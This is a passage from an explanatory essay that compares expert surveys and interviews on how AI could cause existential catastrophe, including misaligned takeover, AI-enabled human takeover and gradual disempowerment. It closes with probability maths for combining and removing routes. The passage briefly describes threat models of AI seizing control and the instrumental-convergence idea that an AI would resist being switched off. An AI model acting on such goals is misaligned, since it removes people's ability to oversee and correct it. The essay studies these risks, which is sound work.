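The 30% is higher than the total risk from the 2020 survey, which had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though the total includes war and misuse and so ought to be higher. One of the people who ran the 2020 survey attributed this to a combination of chance, differences in wording and differences in who replied. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the 2020 survey. The MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% for the second question, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the mean was still 28% without them and the people who named no employer.

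Bensinger also pointed to the answer form. He had left a blank for the answer, but the 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. His own respondents may have felt some pressure to give high answers, since many knew that he considered the risk high. We therefore can't learn anything about the risk from war or misuse by subtracting one survey's median from the other's.

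Bensinger had also overestimated how widely his colleagues shared his concern. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents he could count towards this prediction, 11 (58%) did.

### Interviews about how a catastrophe might happen

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts discussed whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. The most common answer was misaligned takeover, which seven interviewees accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected.

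The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every interview, so McLean advises reading "seven" as "at least seven". These seven accepted the takeover story to some degree, but McLean does not report how many people considered it the main threat. The question also does not capture second choices. Someone who gave takeover a conditional share of 40% and war 35% would name the same most likely route as someone who was certain of takeover.

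Alex Turner was one of the two who rejected the story. He argued that AI systems had not turned out like the genie that misinterprets every wish, since language models usually do what people mean after a few words of instruction. He still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for it. His example was a North Korean government that gets hold of a sophisticated AI and orders it to kill everyone in the United States without revealing who gave the order. Turner was moving probability from misaligned takeover to misuse, and this kind of argument lowers the total risk only if the estimate already included misuse.

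Nora Belrose also thought misaligned takeover unlikely, at about 1%, but gave about 5% to a permanent concentration of wealth and power. At present, most people can earn something by working, which limits how poor they can become. If AI outperformed people at everything, that limit might disappear, and whether the poorest got a share of the new wealth would depend on politics. If these were the only two routes and they excluded each other, Belrose's conditional shares would be:

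takeover: 1/(1 + 5) ≈ 17%; concentration of power: 5/(1 + 5) ≈ 83%

This is one person with two routes in mind, though far from an even split between them.

Belrose's preferred remedy was open-source AI, which would give everyone a system of their own. She accepted that it would make misuse easier but didn't think the danger outweighed the benefit. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source models as an existential threat. The disagreement matters for a disjunctive view because preventing one kind of catastrophe may make another more likely.

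Other interviewees described slower catastrophes. Daniel Filan imagined something close to gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems run an economy that hardly needs human labour, until it no longer makes sense for humans to be in charge. He suggested that people might end up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps with Australia to themselves.

Gillian Hadfield was concerned about AI systems that become part of banking and law without learning to follow social and legal rules. People would stop trusting these institutions, much as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy would collapse. Hadfield thought recovery might be impossible because there is no known method for rebuilding trust. Even so, this collapse seems less certain to be permanent than the outcome in Filan's case, where AI systems keep control of the economy.

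Four interviewees leaned strongly towards the view that any catastrophe would come from a chain of events too complicated to tell as a simple story. Turner predicted a mixture of shifts in wealth, lost jobs and a gradual loss of human control, and Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur. As with Bales's model, such a catastrophe would be hard to match to a single item on the 2020 list.

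The interviewees also differed on questions that affect which routes to catastrophe are possible. Four thought AI would probably advance extremely fast once it could do AI research, as in the original takeover story, and one thought this unlikely. Seven emphasised regulation as a remedy, but two others weren't enthusiastic about it.

McLean chose the interviewees partly for their variety of opinion and background, so the number who held each view isn't a good estimate of its popularity. All the interviewees were at least somewhat persuaded that AI posed an existential risk. McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none were available. Because MIRI respondents gave such high answers in Bensinger's survey, their absence here probably made support for the takeover story look weaker than it was.

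### The 2026 survey of Summit attendees

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people who were about to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more, which raised the mean.

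These figures come close to measuring total risk, but the question didn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause and was mostly thinking of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One didn't count futures in which AI systems were in charge but people's considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

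The organisers then asked whether the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more resources for it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve how well things go if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14.

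The last figure is small, a net shift of about eight steps on the scale across 59 people. If the answers typically differed from their mean by about one step, the standard error would be 1/√59 ≈ 0.13, so the lean towards fewer resources could easily be due to chance.

Views differed more clearly between people with different expectations about AI progress. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. Perhaps the first group thought there was less time to solve the problem. They also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.25 between the expected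 year and the estimate).

Respondents were also given a list of 14 fields and could pick up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% (3/14) would have picked each field. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and US-China relations.

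None of this means that respondents considered AI-enabled human takeover more likely than misaligned takeover. A question about the margin asks where the next person or dollar would do most good, which depends on how much effort is already going into each problem. Imagine that route A has a probability of 15% and 1,000 people working on it, while route B has a probability of 5% and only 20 people. Suppose that a 10% increase in staff removes one hundredth of the risk from either route. Then:

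| | Probability | Extra staff (10%) | Risk removed | Risk removed per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 15% | 100 people | 0.15 points | 0.0015 points |
| Route B | 5% | 2 people | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |

An extra person working on B reduces the risk about 17 times as much as an extra person working on A, although A is three times as likely. Someone who believed these numbers would ask for more resources for B and might want to take some from A.

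Several respondents seem to have reasoned along these lines. One explained that all the issues deserved much more support, so the scores mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. A third thought that politicians and the public would find AI-enabled human takeover easier to understand, which is a reason to expect results from work on it rather than a reason to think it likely.

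The scores do suggest that most respondents thought AI-enabled human takeover likely enough to be worth preventing. More directly, the organisers' summary of attendees' memos for the meeting lists broad agreement that the risks from aligned AI, such as concentrated power and entrenched authoritarian rule, could be as important as alignment and deserved much more attention. Attendees still disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought the problem might be solvable and the worrying signs in current models largely under control, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable models.

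It is unclear how well these results represent the wider field. One commenter objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from a single cluster around effective altruism, which in his view accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He added that the reading list had included memos by prominent members of this cluster, several of which argued for prioritising the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. He thought that polling people after they had read such memos mostly amplified existing voices.

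An organiser accepted that the criticism of the guest list was fair, and that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos and the agenda, which included talks on human takeover. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before reading any of this, though without having the full data to check. The organisers had also soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and memos in favour of more emphasis on risks from aligned AI did well. Their popularity could equally reflect what attendees already believed, so the reading list probably explains some of the enthusiasm but not all of it.

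Another commenter named five groups outside the main cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The median of 25% and the +0.78 are best taken as the views of one influential part of the field.

The first commenter also found the resources question confusing. Some respondents may have wanted more resources for everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that every increase required a cut elsewhere. Two respondents with identical priorities could then give misaligned takeover +1 and −1, with the −1 serving only to offset an increase for something else.

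### The missing repeat of the 2020 question

When AI Impacts compiled its list in May 2023, it knew of only two surveys that asked AI safety and governance experts about these risks, Bensinger's and the 2020 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still lists the lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible as one of the gaps in existing surveys. No later survey appears to have filled this gap by repeating the scenario question.

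More recent polls have covered other controversies. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked a panel of 14 alignment researchers, and then forum readers, about a set of statements. One was that current AI systems are capable of suffering, and another was that benchmarks will become useless because models can tell when they are being tested. The statement closest to a comparison of dangers was that, at the margin, work on preventing vast amounts of suffering matters more than work on existential risk. Like the Summit question, it concerns where additional resources should go, not which outcome is more likely.

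A new survey should be able to find enough respondents, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Choosing the options would be harder. The 2020 list had no separate entry for AI-enabled human takeover, the problem for which Summit attendees most wanted extra resources. Respondents who expected such a takeover would generally have had to count it as misuse. Adding an entry would update the list, but support theory suggests that it would also raise the combined share for human misuse of AI.

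## How AI researchers and forecasters outside the safety field see the routes

Most people who build or study AI do not specialise in safety, and surveys of this wider group are much larger than those of safety researchers. In some of these surveys, respondents judged how likely a catastrophe was or how serious particular dangers were, and in one they named their greatest worry. In the most recent AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. But when considering particular dangers, researchers tend to worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI systems escaping control.

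### Total risk and the wording of the question

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, the group's leader Katja Grace explains that each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

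| Cause | Period | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Any time | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | Any time | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% |

Every respondent also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median probability for "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%.

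The 10% looks odd because the second event in the table can't be more likely than the first. If people lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, AI advances have caused their extinction. One possible explanation, from support theory, is that naming a way for the catastrophe to happen brings more reasons for it to mind. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely a catastrophe would be if people had already lost control.

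The gap is also smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave such answers, depending on the question.

This also matters for the survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% for the general question, twice the 2023 figure. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. With the three wordings combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Opinion therefore probably changed only modestly, even though the median doubled.

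The middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The 2024 median matches the total risk in the 2020 survey of safety researchers, although that survey used a broader definition of catastrophe.

Only 15% of those invited responded in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, so people already worried about AI could have been overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people left in protest at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that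 safety enthusiasts didn't produce the overall median. But this also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered any route to catastrophe.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and thought researchers should assess each risk separately. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey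 should ask. She added that the different concerns together give people more reason to be careful.

Van Erven's objection is serious for anyone who wants to compare routes. A researcher who answers 10% may be thinking only of misaligned takeover, or of five routes that contribute two percentage points each. The wording about human inability to control AI narrows this down a little, but doesn't describe how people would lose control or what would happen next. But leaving the mechanism open lets respondents include routes that nobody has thought to list. Grace's reply is a good defence of asking about total risk, though an estimate of total risk can show whether to take precautions but not which ones.

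Grace acknowledges that it is unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind. Some mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, and she suggests that the word "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. For example, "extinction" might suggest an engineered virus, and "disempowerment" an economy run by machines.

### Concern about particular dangers

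The AI Impacts surveys did ask about specific mechanisms, but in a separate question. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and could also rate "other". In 2023, as AI Impacts reported, at least a third of them considered each scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio gives the following figures for 2024:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
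|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| Powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

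The table doesn't show which route is most likely to end in existential catastrophe. Concern depends on how likely something is as well as how bad it would be, and false information is already common, so a respondent could be extremely concerned about deepfakes without believing they might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Authoritarian control counts as an existential catastrophe only if it lasts and spreads far beyond one country. The 30-year limit also excludes anything respondents expect to happen later.

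The figures show that some respondents took both human misuse and misaligned AI seriously. If 69% were substantially concerned about dangerous groups and 46% about AI with badly set goals, the two percentages add up to 115%, so between 15% and 46% must have been concerned about both. These respondents did not necessarily see the two dangers as routes to existential catastrophe.

A smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, helps explain why opinions on misaligned AI differ so much. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first cluster has good reason to discount misaligned takeover, but could still worry about the other routes. For example, controllable AI would be more useful than uncontrollable AI to a president who wants to abolish elections.

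Only 21% of the experts had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the idea that almost any final goal would give an AI system reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. This idea is central to the argument for misaligned takeover, and the experts least concerned about AI safety were also the least familiar with concepts like it. They may have been unconcerned because they had never met the argument, or they may have had too little concern to look into it. Some experts may also have known the idea without knowing its name. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

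### The single greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers who had posted AI papers online. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, giving each answer up to three labels. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3% of respondents were most worried about existential risk.

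O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people use it and the harm that results. They also criticised the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. One respondent to the London survey was worried about what armed forces, profit-hungry companies and other bad actors would do with systems well short of superintelligence, not about a superintelligent machine going rogue.

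The 3% doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously. As Portfolio points out, someone may consider an extreme risk far from negligible but worry more about other problems day to day. For example, a computer scientist who sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 might still write "jobs" if their daughter has just been replaced by a chatbot at work.

The categories also separate existential risk from some of the routes that could lead to it. "Alignment and control" covered 4.0% of the answers, and "power concentration" 3.9%. One respondent in the first category worried about using AI for increasingly important decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, which is close to part 1 of Christiano's story. Since one answer could have several labels, the share that mentioned existential risk, control or concentrated power could be from 4% to about 11%. Some of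 these answers may not have been about permanent catastrophe, while some answers about malicious use may have been.

The London survey was larger than any of the AI Impacts surveys but had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6%, counting the 7,595 of 99,516 invited people who started the survey. AI Impacts put it at 4%, counting only the 4,260 responses used in the analysis. The London researchers offered no payment, and people with a particular interest in AI's social effects may have been more likely to reply.

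A smaller poll had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought the main risks came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. So at least some researchers who thought the main risks came from AI's use and spread also took the older takeover scenario seriously.

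The topic of an interview can also affect which risks researchers name. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, of whom 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that topic, which makes the contrast with the London survey less surprising. Interviewees' most frequent concerns included concentrated power and rapid AI progress out of public view. Automating AI research could contribute to misaligned takeover, but these interviewees also worried about who would control the technology.

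### Probabilities for separate risks

None of these surveys asked for the probability of each danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comes closer. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

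According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 269 of these experts had at least two years of professional experience in AI risk. Their expertise went well beyond the usual concerns of AI safety, and only nine said they worked at a company developing the most advanced AI.

The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives three examples of catastrophic harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to society on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

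The experts first assumed that governments and companies would continue their existing practices without taking extra measures against AI risks. On this assumption, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts then assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%:

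- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

All 24 remained above 5%.

Most of the catastrophes in question would be far from existential, so this is weaker support for a disjunctive view than it seems. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, and the United States recovered. An AI-assisted cyberattack could do as much damage without permanently reducing humanity's prospects. The low threshold probably also explains why environmental harm is on the list of five, although it rarely appears among the routes to existential catastrophe from AI.

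The 18 probabilities are also not conditional shares, because they add up to at least 180%. The total can exceed 100% because several catastrophes could happen by 2030 and one event could count under several headings. For instance, a cyberattack by a criminal gang might involve weapons, dangerous capabilities and poor computer security. The probabilities are averages, so a minority of very worried experts could have pushed some of them above 10%.

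When the experts chose their top three concerns, no single risk dominated. IDM reports that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% concentration of power, and 22.1% disinformation and influence. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each received 21.6%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5% (3/24), so the leading risks were chosen about twice as often as that. The choices don't show how serious each expert thought the other 21 risks were.

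### Forecasts by people with a good record

The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. According to IDM, the institute's first large tournament produced an estimate of nearly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. But Kauk notes that the superforecasters' and specialists' estimates differed by about a factor of ten.

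The institute also found that the format in which people state a probability can affect their estimates more than who they are. AI Impacts describes a test in which a group of respondents first read about some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

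Grace doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results. A person who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, whereas one would expect them to have come across other examples of tiny risks and lowered their answers. She also knows of nobody who has repeated the test. These are reasonable grounds for not replacing 5% with a microscopic number, but the test is still a reason not to treat small differences between surveys as meaningful.

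The Forecasting Research Institute's newer results concern less extreme events. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked specialists and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% for the specialists and 70% for the superforecasters.

Here the superforecasters were the more worried group, whereas in the tournament they had considered extinction much less likely than the specialists did. The participants and dates were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the view that superforecasters expect AI to cause serious accidents, attacks or economic damage, but doubt that these would get bad enough to end humanity. If so, the two groups disagree more about how severe the harm on each route could get than about whether AI could cause harm.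 Like the AI Impacts questions, the 2026 question combined every way AI might cause the event, so the answers can't show which routes the forecasters had in mind.

### How the format changes the headline

These surveys can seem to contradict one another even when their respondents agree. A hypothetical researcher puts the total risk at 8%. She attributes 4 percentage points to misaligned takeover, 2 to AI-enabled human takeover, and 1 each to war and gradual disempowerment. She expects the most dangerous systems to appear only after 2060, but sees a 30% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will do more than $100 billion in damage by 2030. She thinks most often about fraud, because a criminal recently used a copy of her voice to ask her father for money.

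Here is how she might answer five different questions, and what a newspaper might make of each answer:

| Question | Her answer | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or something similar? | 8% | Scientist sees 1-in-12 chance of AI doom |
| If AI has caused an existential catastrophe, how likely is each route to be the cause? | Misaligned takeover 50%, AI-enabled human takeover 25%, war 12.5%, gradual disempowerment 12.5% | Rogue AI is the biggest danger |
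| How concerned are you about each scenario over the next 30 years? | Extremely about false information, slightly about AI with badly set goals | Researcher fears fakes more than rogue AI |
| How likely is each risk to cause catastrophic harm by 2030? | 30% for cyberattacks | Expert warns of catastrophe by 2030 |
| What one thing worries you most? | Fraud with copied voices | AI expert unconcerned about extinction |

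Her beliefs are the same throughout. Only the last headline is plainly false, but a reader who saw the second and third might think they came from people on opposite sides of a debate.

Of these formats, only the conditional split requires respondents to compare the routes, but it doesn't show how large they think the total risk is. Separate ratings allow respondents to call every danger serious, which may be what they believe, but don't show which dangers they think could end in existential catastrophe unless the question asks about that. An open question avoids suggesting answers, but it records only each respondent's first choice.

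Asking respondents to choose one cause from a list loses just as much information. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 AI language models and asked each to choose the most likely primary cause of such a catastrophe from malicious use, competitive pressure, failures within organisations and loss of control over AI. The median total risk was 10%. Loss of control received 88% of the choices, competitive pressure 10% and malicious use almost none. Each model named only its first choice, so the 88% is not the probability that loss of control would be the cause if a catastrophe happened. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect human writing about AI, including earlier surveys, and they are not independent evidence about the risk. Malicious use came last here but first in the London survey, which is less surprising given that Kauk asked about the cause of an extreme catastrophe, while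 the London survey also covered everyday worries.

None of these formats directly shows whether a person holds a disjunctive view. A better question is how much risk would remain if engineers made misaligned takeover impossible. The imagined researcher would answer about 4%, since she expects the other routes to stay open. Someone who also put the total at 8% but thought misaligned takeover was the only route would answer 0%.

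## How the probabilities of several routes combine

The total risk depends on how much the routes overlap, as well as on the probability of each one. Five routes with a probability of 5% each could give a total risk anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how often the same circumstances would lead to catastrophe by more than one route. The overlap also affects how much blocking one route would reduce the total risk.

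### What "independent" can mean

Someone who calls two routes independent may only mean that they have different descriptions. But "AI systems take over the economy" and "people lose their influence over the state" could describe the same events, in which case adding their probabilities would count one catastrophe twice.

Routes can also be independent in the sense that they have different causes. A general might trust a faulty early-warning system and start a nuclear war, and a terrorist might use AI to design a virus. Neither event would lead to the other, so preventing the war would not prevent the attack.

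Even so, these two routes may not be statistically independent. If weak regulation would make both more likely, learning of the war should raise our estimate of the probability of the attack, even though the war would not cause the attack.

Only statistical independence justifies multiplying the probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

With more than two routes, the same rule must hold for every combination of them, not only for every pair.

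*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes researchers for usually treating existential risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as almost independent, and cites Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) as an example. This criticism seems to apply even more strongly to the routes to AI catastrophe, since they all involve the same technology and often the same companies.

### The range of possible totals

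In the formulas below, p1 is the probability that route 1 would lead to catastrophe if no other route did so first, and p2 and the rest are defined in the same way. This might be true of more than one route in the same future.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures and five routes, each of which would lead to catastrophe in five of them. If these are the same five futures for every route, the total risk is 5%. If no future appears twice, it is 25%. In general:

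max(p1, p2, ..., pn) ≤ total risk ≤ min(1, p1 + p2 + ... + pn)

The total can't be lower than the largest single probability, because that route alone would cause a catastrophe that often. It can't be higher than the sum, because the sum counts every future with a catastrophe at least once. The upper bound is capped at 1 because the sum can exceed 100%. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* traces these bounds to the mathematician George Boole and credits Maurice Fréchet with showing that they are the best possible, meaning that the separate probabilities alone can't narrow the range any further.

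If the routes are statistically independent, the total has an exact value. People escape catastrophe only if they avoid every route, so:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

total risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

If five routes are independent and each has a 5% probability, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%. This is close to the maximum of 25%, the sum of the five probabilities, because any two of the routes would occur together in only 0.25% of futures. Routes with larger probabilities overlap more often, so five independent routes at 20% each give a total of about 67%, although their probabilities add up to 100%.

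The total probability is higher if the routes exclude one another than if they are independent. Routes are exclusive, for example, for a researcher who thinks that sudden progress in AI could lead only to a hostile takeover and gradual progress only to war.

Estimates of the probability that both routes in a pair occur can narrow the range for the total risk. The total is at least the sum of the single probabilities minus the sum of the pair probabilities. Five routes form ten pairs, so if the single probabilities sum to 25% and each pair has a probability of 0.25%, the total is at least 25% − 2.5% = 22.5%.

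### A shared condition

Now suppose that all five routes depend on an arms race in which governments abandon their safety rules, and that the probability of such a race is 10%. If it happens, each route has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of the others. If it doesn't, none of them can. Each route still has a probability of 10% × 50% = 5%, but the total risk is now:

0.10 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 9.7%

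This is less than half of the 22.6% for independent routes. Survey respondents who estimated the probability of each route separately would give the same five answers in both cases.

The total is lower because the catastrophes are concentrated in the same futures. Any two of the routes now both lead to catastrophe in 2.5% of futures, ten times as often as before. Someone who learned that the first route would lead to catastrophe should raise their probability for the second from 5% to 50%, or lower it to about 2.6% if they learned that the first would not.

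A weaker connection has a smaller effect. For example, each route might have a 32% chance of leading to catastrophe with an arms race and a 2% chance without one. Each route's overall probability would still be 5%, but the total risk would be about 17%. A researcher can therefore take five routes seriously without believing that the total risk is much higher than the risk from any one of them.

### Turning conditional shares into probabilities

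In their 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues asked for conditional shares, which can't be used in these formulas. Suppose a respondent gave each of the six options a share of one sixth. Treating these shares as independent probabilities would give a total risk of 1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 67%. But the respondent could have given the same shares even if they thought the total risk was 0.1%.

To convert a share into a probability, one needs an estimate of the total risk:

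P(route i causes the catastrophe) = conditional share of i × total risk

If the total risk is 10%, each of the six scenarios has a probability of about 1.7%. These probabilities add up to 10% whether or not the scenarios are statistically independent, because the question assigns each catastrophe to only one scenario. The formula for independent scenarios would give 9.6%, because it wrongly allows for two of them to occur in the same future.

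One also has to multiply each respondent's shares by that respondent's own total before averaging. For the two researchers in the earlier example, with totals of 40% and 1%, multiplying the average total (20.5%) by the average share for takeover (50%) gives about 10%, but the true average is about 18%. The published averages from the 2020 survey therefore can't be converted reliably, even with the total risk that Alexander reported.

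### What people gain by removing a route

Suppose people make route i impossible and the other routes stay as they were. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe no longer includes the factor (1 − pi). The reduction in total risk is:

gain from removing i = pi × (the product of (1 − pj) for every other route j)

The gain from removing route i is the probability that it would lead to catastrophe and no other route would. This holds even if the routes are not independent, as long as removing one doesn't change the others. For one of five independent routes at 5% each, the gain is 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

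The table compares four cases. In all of them, each of the five routes has a probability of 5%.

| How the routes are related | Total risk | After removing one route | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| They are independent | 22.6% | 18.5% | 4.1 points |
| They share the arms race as a condition | 9.7% | 9.4% | 0.3 points |
| They always coincide | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

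In the third case, preventing the arms race would remove the whole 9.7%, or 31 times as much as removing a single route.

Ord uses a case with larger probabilities to show how uneven the gains can be. There are two independent routes, one with a probability of 10% and the other 90%, so the total risk is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.1) = 91%

Removing the 10% route lowers the total risk from 91% to 90%, while removing the 90% route lowers it to 10%. The larger risk is nine times as likely as the smaller one, but removing it reduces the total by 81 times as much (81 percentage points rather than one). *A Critique of The Precipice* disputes other parts of Ord's chapter on comparing risks but praises its mathematics of combining them.

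The effect is much weaker when all the probabilities are small. With independent routes of 5% and 10%, removing the first lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points and removing the second lowers it by 9.5, so the gains are roughly proportional to the probabilities. Ord's estimates are in this range. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at one in ten and the total from all sources at one in six. If AI risk were independent of the rest, removing it would lower the total by about 9.3 points. If the other catastrophes mostly happened in the same futures as an AI catastrophe, removing AI risk would lower the total by much less.

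Most work makes a route to catastrophe less likely without eliminating it. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) examines how to divide a budget among several independent risks that can be reduced in this way. In one example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first figure to 9% gives a 9% × 40% = 3.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the second to 80% gives only 4% × 80% = 3.2%, although it adds 40 percentage points instead of 5.

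If each extra dollar adds the same amount to the chance of surviving a given risk, the best division depends on the ratio

s / a

where s is the chance of surviving the risk and a is how much that chance rises per dollar. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on it raises the ratio, and once this equals the next lowest, the money should be split between the two.

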